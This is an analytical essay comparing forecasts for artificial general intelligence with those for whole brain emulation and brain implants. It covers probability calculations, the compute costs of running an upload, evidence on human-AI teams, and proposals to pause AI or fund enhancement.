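| Erdil, in Patel | Nov 2026 | Full automation | Median 2040 | Judgement |
| Kurzweil | 2005 | Uploading | End of the 2030s | Exponential trends |
| Schons | 2026 | Generic human emulation | Late 2040s, or 20–50 years later | Trends and interviews |
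| Sandberg | 2014 | Human emulation in real time | Median 2064 | Random simulation |
| Metaculus | Oct 2025 | Full human emulation | Nov 2073 | 173 forecasters |
| Musk | 2017 | Implant usable by healthy people | 2025–2027 | Company target |

### The chance that emulation comes first

Comparing medians shows which technology forecasters expect first, but it doesn't show how likely the opposite order is. To estimate that, divide the future into periods. For each one, multiply the chance that AI arrives then by the chance that emulation already exists, and add up the results:

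P(emulation first) = Σ P(AI arrives in the period) × P(emulation already exists)

Each figure in the second column below is the average of the chances at the start and end of that period in Sandberg's main results. The two AI columns start from published forecasts and fill the gaps with assumptions. The "early" column uses the middle of the AI Futures Project's range, a 50% chance before 2028, and assumes that most of the remaining probability falls soon after. The "late" column uses Erdil's 20% chance before 2029 and 50% before 2040, and assumes that the remaining probability is spread over many later years.

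| AI arrives | Emulation already exists | Early AI | Adds | Late AI | Adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2030 | about 0% | 75% | 0 | 22% | 0 |
| 2030–2039 | 1.2% | 18% | 0.2 | 28% | 0.3 |
| 2040–2052 | 13.7% | 4% | 0.5 | 20% | 2.7 |
| 2053–2063 | 37.5% | 1% | 0.4 | 10% | 3.8 |
| 2064–2079 | 62.5% | 1% | 0.6 | 10% | 6.3 |
| 2080 or later | 87.5% | 1% | 0.9 | 10% | 8.8 |
| **Chance that emulation is first** | | | **about 3%** | | **about 22%** |

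Erdil's later date for AI therefore makes emulation about eight times as likely to come first, although AI is still much more likely to do so. Counting the runs in which emulation never arrives lowers emulation's chances of coming first to about 2% and 17%. Moving every emulation date ten years earlier, closer to what Schons expects, raises them to about 6% and 32%.

Most of the 22% comes from the 30% of cases in which AI arrives after 2052, which Erdil's published numbers don't cover. If the half of his probability that lies after 2040 all fell between 2040 and 2052, his median would still be 2040, but the 22% would drop to about 7%. Judging whether emulation might arrive first therefore requires knowing how likely AI forecasters think a very long delay is, which a median does not show.

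Forecasters who have directly considered whether AI or brain emulation will come first also expect AI. By October 2025, 434 people had answered Metaculus' *Will human brain emulation be the first successful route* (2016), and their combined estimate was a 1.3% chance that emulation will be the first route to human-level digital intelligence. That is close to the early-AI result, although the estimate is a year older than the latest forecasts.

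### Why the two dates are linked

The calculation treats the dates for AGI and emulation as independent, but they are not. The clearest link is that AGI would help scientists build emulations. This does not affect which comes first, because the help would start only after AGI had arrived. Sandberg's model contains no AGI, so its emulation dates exclude that help, as the comparison requires.

These forecasts are poorly suited to estimating how far emulation will lag behind AI. Subtracting a 2028 date for AI from a 2064 date for emulation gives 36 years, but the most optimistic estimates suggest that emulation could follow highly capable AI within a year or two. If so, someone who expects AI in 2028 should expect emulation around 2030. Forecasters on Metaculus seem to doubt that it will follow so quickly. In November 2025, they estimated a 1% chance that human mind uploading will have happened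 five years after AGI (will_aldred, 2024). They may think the biology will take longer, or that the first AGI will be too weak to help much. A forecast of 2073 is hard to interpret without knowing when the same people expect AGI and how much they think it will help.

A war, a depression or a long stall in chip-making would probably delay both AI and emulation. If AI arrives after 2052, emulation is therefore likely to be late too, so the 22% figure is probably too high. AI that falls short of AGI has the opposite effect, since it could help brain researchers before AGI arrives. But it would have to save them many years to matter much, since even a ten-year gain in every case raises the figure only from 22% to 32%.

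Traders in a small play-money prediction market, *Conditional on no AGI, will a human brain be uploaded before 2053?*, gave a 38% chance of an upload by then if AI stays below human level, compared with 25% in Sandberg's model. This is weak evidence because the market has so few participants. One commenter there, who co-wrote *The Prospects of Whole Brain Emulation within the next Half-Century* (2014), reported having become much more pessimistic over time about emulation arriving before AGI.

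### Predictions about brains

Kurzweil has the longest record. In 1999 he published well over a hundred predictions for 2009, and he later graded 86% of them correct or essentially correct. But volunteers organised by the researcher Stuart Armstrong judged a little over 40% of them true or mostly true, and only about a quarter of his predictions for 2019.

His predictions about intelligence did better than that average suggests. When he named 2029 for human-level AI in 1999, many experts thought it absurdly early, and some forecasters now think it may be slightly late. But he was wrong about how AI would advance. In 2005 he expected researchers to have effective software models of human intelligence by the mid-2020s, largely by reverse-engineering the brain. By then AI could do much of what he had imagined, but brain models had only reached the level of a fly's brain.

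Henry Markram, who led the Blue Brain project in Switzerland, told a conference in July 2009 that scientists could build a working model of the human brain within ten years. In 2013 the European Union made his larger proposal, the Human Brain Project, one of its flagship research programmes. In 2014 hundreds of neuroscientists signed an open letter criticising that project's narrow aims and management, and Markram soon lost control of it. In 2015 his Blue Brain team published a simulation of about 31,000 neurons from a rat's cortex, or one for every 2.8 million neurons in a human brain.

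The project ended in 2023 after spending about €600 million. It produced a detailed atlas of the human brain, shared computing services, chips inspired by neurons, and models that may help surgeons plan epilepsy operations, but it did not produce a simulated human brain. This is fair evidence against Markram's ten-year forecast, which he had made before anyone had the data such a model would need. Because the project changed its goals along the way, it was not a fair test of whether €600 million could buy a simulated brain.

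In 2017 Musk predicted that healthy people would be able to use Neuralink's device within a period that ends in April 2027. The company has so far implanted it only in patients, so he will almost certainly miss that date. He also said in 2017 that the company hoped to have a product for people with severe brain injuries in about four years, but more than nine years later it has none on the market. In July 2019 he hoped to operate on the first patient by the end of 2020, about 17 months later. The first operation took four and a half years to happen, roughly three times as long as he had hoped.

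This may have as much to do with Musk as with implants. He also missed his 2016 forecast that a Tesla would drive itself across the United States by the end of 2017, although that task mostly involved software. Markram was seeking money for a large project. People in either position have reasons to promise early dates, so their misses cannot show how far off a disinterested forecast would have been.

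### Predictions about AI

Many recent AI forecasts, by contrast, have underestimated progress. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt of the University of California, Berkeley, paid professional forecasters to predict scores on AI tests. They expected the best model to get about 13% on a set of competition mathematics problems by the middle of 2022, but it got 50%. In 2022 the AI researchers Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky published estimates of the chance that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Christiano put it at less than 8%, and Yudkowsky at more than 16%. Models from two companies reached gold-medal standard in July 2025.

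Kokotajlo has revised his dates repeatedly. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* puts his median for AGI at roughly 2070 in 2018, 2050 in early 2020 and 2030 by late 2020, with the first two inferred from the odds he gave for 2040. The date from the survey of AI researchers changed too, moving 13 years earlier between 2022 and 2023, to 2047. These revisions show that people were surprised, but AGI has not arrived, so nobody can yet check whether the new dates are right.

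AI has also fallen short of forecasts. In 1965 the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person could do. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress during 2025 had gone at about 65% of the speed their scenario described, a figure later revised to 75%. Forecasts from their group, the AI Futures Project, also moved in both directions within eighteen months. During 2025 one member moved his AGI median back from 2031 to 2035. The group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved Kokotajlo's date for an AI that could replace a company's programmers forward from late 2029 to mid-2028.

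These missed forecasts give some reason to expect brain implants later than companies predict, and to be wary of assuming that AI will be slow. They are too few and too varied to show how much later the implants will come. The best-known predictions also tend to be the boldest, and people remember the clearest failures. A missed date doesn't show that a technology is impossible. Simon's date of 1985 was wrong, but much of what he described now exists.

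Forecasts that can be checked soon will provide better evidence. The AI Futures Project forecasts a superhuman AI researcher by the end of 2027, and Neuralink is due to have an implant with 25,000 electrodes by the end of 2028. Schons allowed three to eight years for emulating a fly or a young zebrafish, which means sometime between 2029 and 2034. His later dates depend on that first success, so if neither animal has been emulated by 2034, a human emulation in the late 2040s will look much less likely.

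## Whether an augmented or uploaded person could match AI

Even if implants or uploading arrive in time, augmented or uploaded people will have to compete with the AI that exists by then. A hybrid of brain and machine might do this easily, but only because most of it is AI. The useful comparison is therefore between the hybrid and its machine part working alone. If both do equally well, the human part adds nothing to the hybrid's performance.

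### How small the human part would be

In *The Artilect War*, Hugo de Garis, a computer scientist who then led an artificial-brain project in China, argued that an advanced cyborg would hardly differ from a machine. He estimated that the brain has 100 billion neurons with 10,000 synapses each, and that each synapse carries at most about 10 bits a second, for a total of 10¹⁶ bits a second. He then imagined a handheld object of a trillion trillion atoms, each storing one bit and able to switch a thousand trillion times a second. By his rounding, the object would process about 10⁴⁰ bits a second, a trillion trillion times as many as the brain.

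In de Garis's *The Coming Artilect War* (2012), a mother adds a grain of such matter to her newborn's brain, and the baby becomes "an artilect in human disguise". "Artilect" is his word for an artificial intellect far beyond ours. In an interview for Vice, he told Bayley that the grain would outperform the brain by a factor of about a billion, but *Humanity Won't Be Augmented, It Will Be Drowned* (de Garis, 2012) puts the factor at a quintillion (a billion billion) for a cubic millimetre of sand.

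The larger figure is the one that follows from his assumptions. A cubic millimetre of quartz contains about 8 × 10¹⁹ atoms, so its advantage over the brain would be

(8 × 10¹⁹ atoms × 10¹⁵ switches a second) ÷ 10¹⁶ bits a second = 8 × 10¹⁸,

or eight quintillion.

Those assumptions are close to the limits of physics. De Garis expected computers to store one bit per atom by about 2020. IBM researchers stored a bit on a single atom in 2017, but they needed a special microscope and temperatures near absolute zero. Heat is a bigger problem. Ordinary computers constantly erase bits, and at room temperature each erasure releases at least 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. If each switching operation in the grain erased a bit, the grain would give off more than 200 trillion watts, over ten times as much power as humanity uses.

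In the interview *Hugo de Garis* (Nason, 2007), de Garis said the machine would use reversible computing, which avoids this heat by never erasing information. But nobody has built a powerful reversible computer, and known designs save energy partly by switching slowly, which makes them poorly suited to a thousand trillion switches a second. De Garis also accepts that a high bit rate would not produce intelligence without the right circuitry.

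His argument works with much smaller numbers. If the machine part did only a thousand times as much processing as the brain, the human share would be about 0.1%. But a small share can still matter, just as a captain supplies almost none of the power that moves a ship yet decides where it goes. A brain could direct a hybrid in this way if it made only occasional decisions. If the machine had to wait for the brain at every step, the hybrid would be slower than the machine alone.

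De Garis was therefore not predicting that cyborgs would lose to AI. They would roughly match it, because they would be nearly all AI.

Kurzweil (2001) made a similar concession in *Response to Stephen Hawking*. Hawking, a physicist, had suggested that people could keep up through genetic engineering and direct links between brains and computers. Kurzweil rejected genetic engineering as far too slow, because he expected machines to overtake humans before the first engineered children grew up. He welcomed direct links and expected nanobots to add trillions of connections to each brain, but he thought this would keep pace with AI only for "a couple of additional decades", until around the middle of the century. Citing Moravec, he wrote that a hybrid brain would eventually be "99.999…% nonbiological".

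Kurzweil saw this as the next step for a civilisation of humans and their technology, not as a defeat, because machine intelligence would derive from human intelligence. By that standard, humans would keep pace even if nobody had an implant, because people designed the AI. This is too loose a standard for anyone who wants to know whether they could keep up themselves.

A brain-like exocortex might keep its owner roughly human, but Sotala and Yampolskiy also report Nick Bostrom's worry that people might hand over so many skills to non-conscious external modules that they would stop experiencing anything. Such people could outcompete uploads who refused the modules.

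Goertzel agrees with de Garis that machines could become far more intelligent than humans, but he is not convinced that they would probably wipe people out. They might go elsewhere and leave humans alone, which would let humans survive but would not help them keep pace. He thinks nobody can know which will happen, just as ants can't predict whether people moving to a new continent will destroy their colonies.

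Phil Kennedy, the neurologist who had electrodes implanted in his own brain, was more hopeful about hybrids. In *Brain-machine interfaces as a challenge to the "moment of singularity"* (2014), he suggested that brains with unlimited memory, calculation and communication would have a competitive edge. But AI can have all of those without a brain, so a hybrid would be ahead only if the brain contributed something the AI lacked.

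### People and AI working together today

Anyone who works with a chatbot already forms a loose hybrid with it, connected by a keyboard and screen. Researchers can compare such pairs with the same AI working alone.

Chess has the longest record. In 1997 Garry Kasparov, then world champion, lost a match to IBM's computer Deep Blue. The next year he played Veselin Topalov in a match where both could consult a computer. Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 at rapid chess a month earlier, but with computers they drew 3–3. In 2005 an online tournament admitted any combination of people and machines. Two American amateurs with three ordinary computers won it, ahead of grandmasters who also had computers. Kasparov credited their skill in managing the machines, and people who expect humans working with AI to stay ahead of AI alone have often cited the result.

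The advantage faded as chess programs improved, because a person who overrules a much stronger player usually picks a worse move. In correspondence chess, players have days for each move and may use any program. Nearly all games in its recent world championship finals have been draws, so even experts rarely find a winning idea that their opponent's computer has missed. Human help was valuable for perhaps ten to twenty years after Deep Blue's victory. That is close to Kurzweil's couple of decades, but chess has fixed rules and a clear winner, so the period could be longer in work where people disagree about what counts as a good result.

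In 2024 Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone of MIT combined the results of 106 experiments that tested people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two was better by itself. Combining them tended to help when people were better than the AI, but when the AI was better, the combination tended to do worse than the AI alone.

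Two of the experiments illustrate the difference. In one, people identifying birds in photographs got 81% right, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. In the other, people spotting fake hotel reviews got 55% right, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%. People seemed to know when to trust the AI about birds, but they overruled it too often about reviews. Results were more encouraging for creating things, such as text or images, than for making decisions, though far fewer experiments covered creative work. All the experiments date from before mid-2023, when AI was much weaker.

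Later trials mostly fit this pattern. In 2025, Ethan Goh, Jonathan Chen and colleagues asked 92 doctors how they would treat patients described in written cases. Doctors who could use GPT-4 scored 6.5 percentage points higher than those with only the usual references, but no better than GPT-4 alone. The same year, Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues studied 776 Procter & Gamble employees who were developing product ideas. One person with AI did about as well as two people without it. The researchers did not test AI alone, so their study shows that AI helped people, but not whether people improved on the AI.

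In 2026 Andrew Bean, Adam Mahdi and colleagues published a trial in which about 1,300 members of the British public tried to work out what was wrong in medical scenarios. Given the full scenarios, language models alone named a relevant condition about 95% of the time. People using the same models did so less than 35% of the time, no better than people using whatever sources they normally would. Those using the models often left out important details when describing the symptoms, or failed to pick the right answer from the model's suggestions.

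A brain implant might help with part of this if it could pass on everything a person knew about their symptoms, because fewer details would be lost. But a faster link would not help the person judge which suggestion to believe. An implant that made its user accept every answer from the AI would solve that problem, and the pair would then perform as well as the AI alone.

People can still contribute a lot where AI is weak, which in 2026 includes much open-ended research. They can also contribute things that accuracy tests don't measure, such as knowledge of what they want. But evidence from chess and medicine suggests that people contribute less to a task as AI gets better at it, and that they can make the results worse while still being sure they are helping.

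### What an emulation would cost to run

An upload's thoughts would not be limited by the capacity of a link between brain and machine, but someone would have to pay for its computing. A rough estimate from 2026 assumes a fairly detailed model of 86 billion neurons and 170 trillion synapses, all updated 10,000 times a second. Running it would take about 1.4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second, 98% of them for synapses. An H100 chip can do 6.7 × 10¹³ such operations a second, so the calculations alone would need more than 200,000 chips. Moving the data in and out of memory that often would raise the number to between 400,000 and a million.

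Most of those updates would change nothing, because neurons in the cortex fire only one to five times a second on average. If the program updates a synapse only when a signal arrives, the amount of computing falls to between a tenth and a fiftieth. The main constraint is then memory. The data for each synapse take up 16 to 32 bytes, or roughly 3 to 5 petabytes for the whole brain. (A petabyte is a million gigabytes.) Storing some numbers less precisely and leaving out many of the weakest synapses might reduce this to about 2 petabytes. Since an H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, an emulation would need

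2 × 10¹⁵ bytes ÷ (8 × 10¹⁰ bytes per chip) = 25,000 chips,

which the estimate rounds down to 20,000. At $2 per chip-hour, that is $40,000 an hour, or about $350 million for a year of continuous running.

By the same estimate, the top speed is about five times that of a living brain. The model advances in steps of a tenth of a millisecond of simulated time, and all the chips must finish one step before any can start the next. Each of the 20,000 chips handles about 4.3 million neurons and takes about 11 microseconds to update them. At five times human speed, the system has 20 microseconds for each step, which leaves 9 for the chips to exchange signals. At ten times human speed, it has only 10 microseconds, less than the chips need to update their neurons.

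Using more chips would give each one less work but cost more. At a hundred times human speed, however, each step would last one microsecond, about as long as a message takes to travel between two chips and back, so that speed does not look possible for a model this detailed on hardware like today's. Hanson expected uploads to run many times faster than ordinary brains, and Moravec imagined hardware on which an upload could do a year's thinking in one second, about 30 million times human speed.

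A senior professional costs about $200 an hour. An emulation of the same person running at human speed would cost 200 times as much, or about $40,000 an hour. At five times human speed, it would do five hours' work in each hour, so the cost per hour of work would fall to about $8,000, which is still 40 times the professional's wage.

The comparison with AI is worse for emulation. The 20,000 chips could instead run between 1,250 and 2,500 copies of a leading AI model, at 8 to 16 chips per copy. If future models needed 100 chips each, the same chips could still run 200 copies, and each copy can usually serve many users at once. A leading model can write a 2,000-word memo for less than 10 cents, while an emulated writer who took three hours at human speed would cost $120,000. Models that reason at length before answering cost more, but even at a hundred times the price, the memo would cost less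 than $10.

Emulations would also be scarce. One forecast put the world's stock of AI chips at about 40 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2026. The whole stock would support about 2,000 emulations, and 1% of it would support 20.

The table shows how much the hourly cost changes with the main assumptions.

| Assumption | H100-equivalents | Cost per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Central estimate | 20,000 | $40,000 |
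| Every synapse kept | 40,000 | $80,000 |
| More of the weak synapses left out | 10,000 | $20,000 |
| Every synapse updated at every step | 400,000–1,000,000 | $800,000–$2 million |
| Central estimate, at $1 per chip-hour | 20,000 | $20,000 |

The result therefore depends mainly on the computer updating synapses only when signals arrive, and on how much information it must store about them. Nobody has tested how many synapses a detailed emulation could lose before it stopped behaving like the original person. The level of detail could matter even more. An emulation that had to track individual molecules would need far more computing resources than anything in the table, but it could need much less if very simple neurons were enough.

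### Ways to make emulations cheaper

To match a $200 wage, an emulation would have to become 40 to 200 times cheaper, depending on its speed. If the cost of computing and memory halved every two and a half years, a 200-fold reduction would take about 19 years. AI would get cheaper during those years too, so an emulation that cost no more than a human worker might still be no closer to competing with AI.

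Special hardware could speed this up. Intel's Hala Point, a research machine from 2024, has 1,152 chips that work like networks of firing neurons. It can hold 1.15 billion neurons and 128 billion synapses, and Intel says it can run that many neurons 20 times as fast as a brain. Holding 170 trillion synapses would take about 1,330 of these machines, which would draw at most about 3.5 megawatts, a quarter of the power that 20,000 H100s use. But their neurons are simpler than those in the estimate, and nobody has shown that so many machines could exchange signals fast enough to maintain that speed.

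Even if memory were free, an emulation would still cost roughly $10,000 an hour, because the remaining calculations would require about 5,000 H100s.

Another approach is to train a smaller neural network to imitate the emulation. This might work well for the next few seconds of a person's behaviour, but it is much less clear that the network would learn how the person's beliefs and memories develop over years. To teach it that, researchers might have to run the full emulation for years of simulated life. Each simulated year would cost about $70 million at five times human speed, and the emulated person might have to live through them all just to produce training data.

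Joseph Carlsmith's 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds AI safety research, gives more reason for optimism. Carlsmith thought 10¹⁵ operations a second would more likely than not be enough for a machine to do the brain's tasks as well as the brain does, given the right software. About 15 H100s, which together cost $30 an hour, could do that even without their special circuits for AI. If uploads were that cheap to run, they would undercut most professionals.

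But Carlsmith was estimating the computing power needed to do what the brain does by any method, and he warned that the right software might be very hard to create. Fifteen H100s have 1.2 terabytes of memory in total, less than a thousandth of the central estimate for storing an emulation's synapses. A program that fit in that memory would have to leave out nearly all the detail that a brain scan is supposed to capture. Anyone who knew how to leave it out without losing ability could build an AI the same way, without scanning anybody. So Carlsmith's figure is at least as encouraging for AI as for uploads.

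It does allow for an upload that starts as a faithful copy and gradually loses detail. Moravec worried about how much the upload could lose before it became someone else.

### Changing in order to compete

Moravec imagined uploads and AIs living in a free market, where they trade their work for memory and processing time. Those that earn too little shrink and disappear, or merge with others. An upload is at a disadvantage because its mind expects a physical world. Its computer has to present accounts as piles of coins and data as books or treasure chests, and its mind must then turn these back into abstract ideas. Moravec compared the upload to a diver in a heavy suit among acrobatic dolphins. A few uploads might make a living from art with a human flavour, but most would feel strong pressure to replace parts of themselves with more efficient programs.

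The first replacements might be fairly harmless. About 69 billion of the brain's 86 billion neurons are in the cerebellum, which is best known for coordinating movement, and most of them are tiny cells with few synapses. If a simpler program did their work, each chip in the 2026 estimate would update its neurons in a little over 2 microseconds instead of 11, and the emulation could perhaps run at ten times human speed. The program would have to be good, because damage to the cerebellum can also affect planning and emotion, but few people would say that such an upload had stopped being human.

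This would leave the memory requirement almost unchanged, since most synapses are elsewhere. To reduce its computing needs much further, an upload would have to simplify its cortex, which handles most remembering, reasoning and planning. Moravec thought that an upload that replaced these parts with programs bought from AIs would no longer be human. In *The Senses Have No Future*, he describes a similar choice for people who never upload. They can adopt the machinery of robots and become robots themselves, or they can "retire into obscurity".

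Competition could change the population of uploads even if none of them altered their own minds. Sotala and Yampolskiy describe Hanson's argument that employers would make many copies of the uploads who worked best and did not mind being copied. Before long, most uploads would be copies of people who cared little about being deleted as long as another copy survived. An upload who wanted to stay unique might live comfortably but would have little influence.

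Whether a transformed upload would count as a human keeping pace with AI depends partly on what makes someone the same person. People change a lot between the ages of five and fifty without becoming someone else, so gradual change alone does not disqualify an upload. If the upload kept its memories and could explain why it had chosen each change, many people would accept it as the same person, even if Moravec would not call it human.

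It would still be unclear whether the person or the purchased programs were doing the competing. Researchers could find out by running the programs without the rest of the upload. If the programs did just as well alone, the upload would be like de Garis's baby with the grain of sand. If they did worse without the upload's memories and judgement, a human mind would still be contributing something that AI could not supply by itself. In some kinds of work today, people with AI do better than AI alone. An upload would have to add something to much stronger AI, at a price that someone was willing to pay.

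## Whether funding or a slowdown of AI could change the order

Most forecasts for AI and emulation assume that governments and funders will carry on much as they do now, but some people think the order of arrival is partly a choice. In 2002 Nick Bostrom proposed differential technological development, which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up those that protect against them. He thought that if science continues, somebody will eventually develop almost every important technology that is possible, so trying to prevent one forever is probably futile. The order can still matter a great deal. For example, a vaccine can stop an epidemic if it is ready before the virus spreads, but it saves far fewer lives if it arrives a year later.

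It isn't obvious which technologies count as protective. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom was fairly positive about raising human intelligence, because more capable people might be better at foreseeing the dangers of AI, even if they also built it sooner. He was less sure about emulation. A world that developed emulation first would still face AI later, so it would go through two dangerous transitions instead of one. Partial progress on emulation could also help AI developers, as *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* argues.

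### Pausing AI to enhance people

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares want to stop AI first and enhance people afterwards. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit, and their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that building superintelligence with anything like today's methods would kill everyone. The book's website explains the role of enhancement in *Why would making humans smarter help?*

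Yudkowsky and Soares's argument is about alignment, the problem of building AI whose goals are compatible with human survival and wellbeing. They think the problem is solvable, but that today's researchers can't reliably tell a real solution from one that only seems right, much as alchemists believed they were close to making gold. In most fields, researchers discover their mistakes when something fails and then try again, but a failure with superintelligence might leave nobody to do so. Yudkowsky and Soares also reject using AI to solve alignment, because an AI capable of solving it would already be dangerous, and nobody would know how to check its answer.

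People one or two steps more capable than Einstein might notice their own mistakes before acting on them. They would still have human brains and emotions, so Yudkowsky and Soares expect them to have much the same motives as everyone else. Enhanced people would only have to work out how to build superintelligence safely, not match it themselves. That work might take them years or decades, so Yudkowsky and Soares say enhancement is "not a plan that can run alongside AI development", and that the first step is to shut down the leading AI companies. They are very unsure whether enhancement would work and want humanity to try other approaches too.

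MIRI has drafted a treaty to bring about such a halt. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), countries that signed would agree not to develop superintelligence or let anyone in their jurisdiction work towards it. They could use sanctions against others and, if all else failed, narrow cyber or military attacks on facilities developing it. No such agreement is in force. A commenter on *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* likes the idea of pausing until uploads or enhanced people exist, but thinks the treaty lacks a good exit plan because it would also slow ordinary safety research.

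The AI Futures Project has a less drastic proposal, which is to delay superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). That delay alone would probably not be long enough for emulation to arrive first, because only 2.4% of the runs in Sandberg's model produced an emulation before 2040, and Schons's optimistic date is the late 2040s. But uploads might arrive before superintelligence if human-level AI helped with brain research during the delay.

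### Grants for enhancement and emulation

A few funders already support this kind of work because of AI. In 2026 the Survival and Flourishing Fund offered $2 million to $4 million for human self-enhancement, with money from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. In its announcement, the fund describes intelligence enhancement as "an alternative path for humans to keep pace with AI". It planned to recommend recipients by the end of November.

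The Foresight Institute, a non-profit in San Francisco, has backed emulation for similar reasons. In *Exciting announcement*, it hoped that faster emulation research could lead to "a re-ordering of technology arrival". Its *AI Safety Grant RFP* (2025) offered $4.5 million to $5.5 million a year across four areas, including neurotechnology "to Integrate with or Compete Against AGI". This area covered brain-computer interfaces, full emulations, and cheaper "lo-fi" emulations that train AI on recordings of a person's brain and behaviour. The institute's *AI-first science* suggests that emulations could be easier to understand and align than other AI.

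Much of the interest in enhancement is in biotechnology rather than implants or uploading. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who helps choose the Survival and Flourishing Fund's recipients, favours reprogenetics, which would let parents make genetic choices for their future children. In *SFF's HSEE grant round* (2026), Benson-Tilsen argues that reprogenetics is the approach most likely to work, because scientists could copy gene variants already associated with high intelligence without having to understand the brain. Benson-Tilsen is sceptical of emulation, mainly because of its dangers. Interfaces seem more interesting to Benson-Tilsen, who nevertheless doesn't know how to speed them up or how they would make anyone much more intelligent. Yudkowsky and Soares also write mostly about biotechnology.

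Even if a clinic could offer strong enhancement in 2030, the first enhanced children would not reach their mid-twenties until around 2055. Benson-Tilsen considers an AI pause important, but thinks nobody should be confident AGI will come soon.

### How much a head start is worth

*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* contains a simple model of whether funding emulation in advance would make a difference during a pause. In the model, the pause begins after AI has become good enough to do most of the research. The pause has the same chance *h* of collapsing each month. Emulations take *T* months to build, and early funding makes them arrive *D* months sooner.

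1. The pause survives its first month with probability 1 − *h*, and its first two with probability (1 − *h*)². If *h* is small, it survives *t* months with a probability of about e^(−*ht*), where e is about 2.718. Its average length is 1/*h* months.
2. Without early funding, emulations arrive before the pause collapses with probability e^(−*hT*). With it, they need only *T* − *D* months, so the probability is e^(−*h*(*T* − *D*)).
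3. Funding makes a difference only if the pause collapses between those two dates. The chance of that is e^(−*h*(*T* − *D*)) − e^(−*hT*), which equals e^(−*hT*) × (e^(*hD*) − 1).
4. When *hD* is small, e^(*hD*) − 1 is very close to *hD*. The benefit is then about *hD* × e^(−*hT*).
5. If *h* is very low, the pause would have lasted long enough anyway, and if *h* is very high, it collapses before emulations are ready even with funding. The benefit is greatest in between. Its slope as *h* changes is *D* × e^(−*hT*) × (1 − *hT*), which is zero when *h* = 1/*T*.
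6. Putting *h* = 1/*T* into the formula gives a maximum benefit of *D*/(e*T*).

The memo assumes that emulations would take 12 months and that $100 million spent in advance would save 0.3 months:

0.3 ÷ (2.718 × 12) ≈ 0.9%

So even if the pause had an average length of one year, the most favourable case, the money would change the outcome only about one time in 110.

The 0.3-month figure comes from a guess about how much early work would still be useful. If AGI were five years away, the whole field might spend $250 million by then, and all of that work might save one month, because AI would redo most of it faster and better. The memo attributes 30% of that month to the $100 million. Even $1 billion would save only half a month.

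Advocates of a large programme would say that it could save years, but the short formula doesn't work for savings that large. With a saving of five years, or 60 months, and *T* still at 12, it would give a benefit of 184%, which is impossible for a probability. Funding can't save more time than the work would have taken. The approximation in step 4 also gets worse as *D* approaches *T*. If funding saved a quarter of the time, the short formula would give 9%, and the exact one in step 3 would give a maximum of 11%. The figures are 18% and 25% for half the time, and 28% and 47% for three quarters.

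Funding could save years only if emulation would otherwise take many years, so AI would have to be paused before it could do most of the research. Suppose emulation would then take 20 years, roughly Schons's optimistic estimate, and a large programme cut this to 10. The memo provides some support for a saving of that size, since $1 billion is 10 to 50 times the field's annual funding, or naively a decade or more of progress. The table compares the two cases using the exact formula.

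| Average length of the pause | Benefit of saving 0.3 months out of 12 | Benefit of saving 10 years out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.9% | under 0.01% |
| 2 years | 0.8% | 0.7% |
| 5 years | 0.4% | 12% |
| 14 years | 0.2% | 25% |
| 50 years | 0.05% | 15% |

With an average pause of 14 years, the programme would raise the chance that emulations arrive in time from about 24% to 49%. The memo's 0.9% doesn't rule this out, because the memo is about a different situation. But the programme would be almost useless in a pause of only a year or two.

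It is hard to say how long a pause would last. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons in 1958, and the Soviet Union started again less than three years later. Bans on human cloning have held for more than twenty years, but human cloning, unlike AI, was never worth much money. The chance of a pause collapsing could fall over time as countries got used to the rules, or rise as cheaper chips made the rules easier to break.

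A pause might not help the other kinds of enhancement in time either. If the number of electrodes in implants kept doubling every six years, it would grow only about fivefold in 14 years. Genetically enhanced children would need about 25 years to be born and grow up, and a pause with an expected length of 14 years would have about a 17% chance of lasting 25.

The benefit also depends on whether a pause happens and whether emulations would be useful. The memo gives a 10% chance that they would be useful and a 10% chance that world politics would then permit a pause. It assumes that emulations arriving in time would cut the risk of an existential catastrophe by 10 percentage points. Multiplying by all three figures reduces a 0.9% benefit to about 9 in a million, and a 25% benefit to 250 in a million. The second result is probably too high, because governments are less likely to agree to a 14-year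 pause than to a one-year pause.

All three 10% figures are guesses. The estimate of usefulness is low partly because an upload might not think like the original person. Drugs and lack of sleep can change someone's memory and mood by altering the chemistry of their synapses, so an emulation with slightly wrong update rules might behave like someone permanently drunk. Making an upload much more intelligent would be a far bigger change. Yudkowsky and Soares avoid some of this problem by proposing modest enhancement of living people.

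### What money could buy

Schons and the memo differ on how much a lack of money is holding emulation back. Schons budgets $100 million for an insect-sized emulation, including $25 million for recording the brains of about 50 animals and $50 million for mapping the same brains. Another $1 million would pay for a reference map with molecular labels, and $10 million for a virtual body and experiments on chemical signalling. The budget also includes a $15 million reserve.

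The budget has a question mark instead of a cost for two sets of further experiments, one on how connections grow and disappear and the other on how chemicals such as dopamine interact. An emulation would need both to learn as an animal does. The $100 million covers only the work researchers already know how to do, so the full cost could be much higher.

The memo roughly estimates what it might cost to work out the update rules. For each measurement, researchers would grow a neuron, stimulate it, preserve it at a chosen moment and examine its molecules. A million measurements would cost about $100 million, and a hundred million would cost $5 billion to $10 billion. Nobody knows how many they would need. The rules are probably similar between people, so researchers might have to pay most of this only once.

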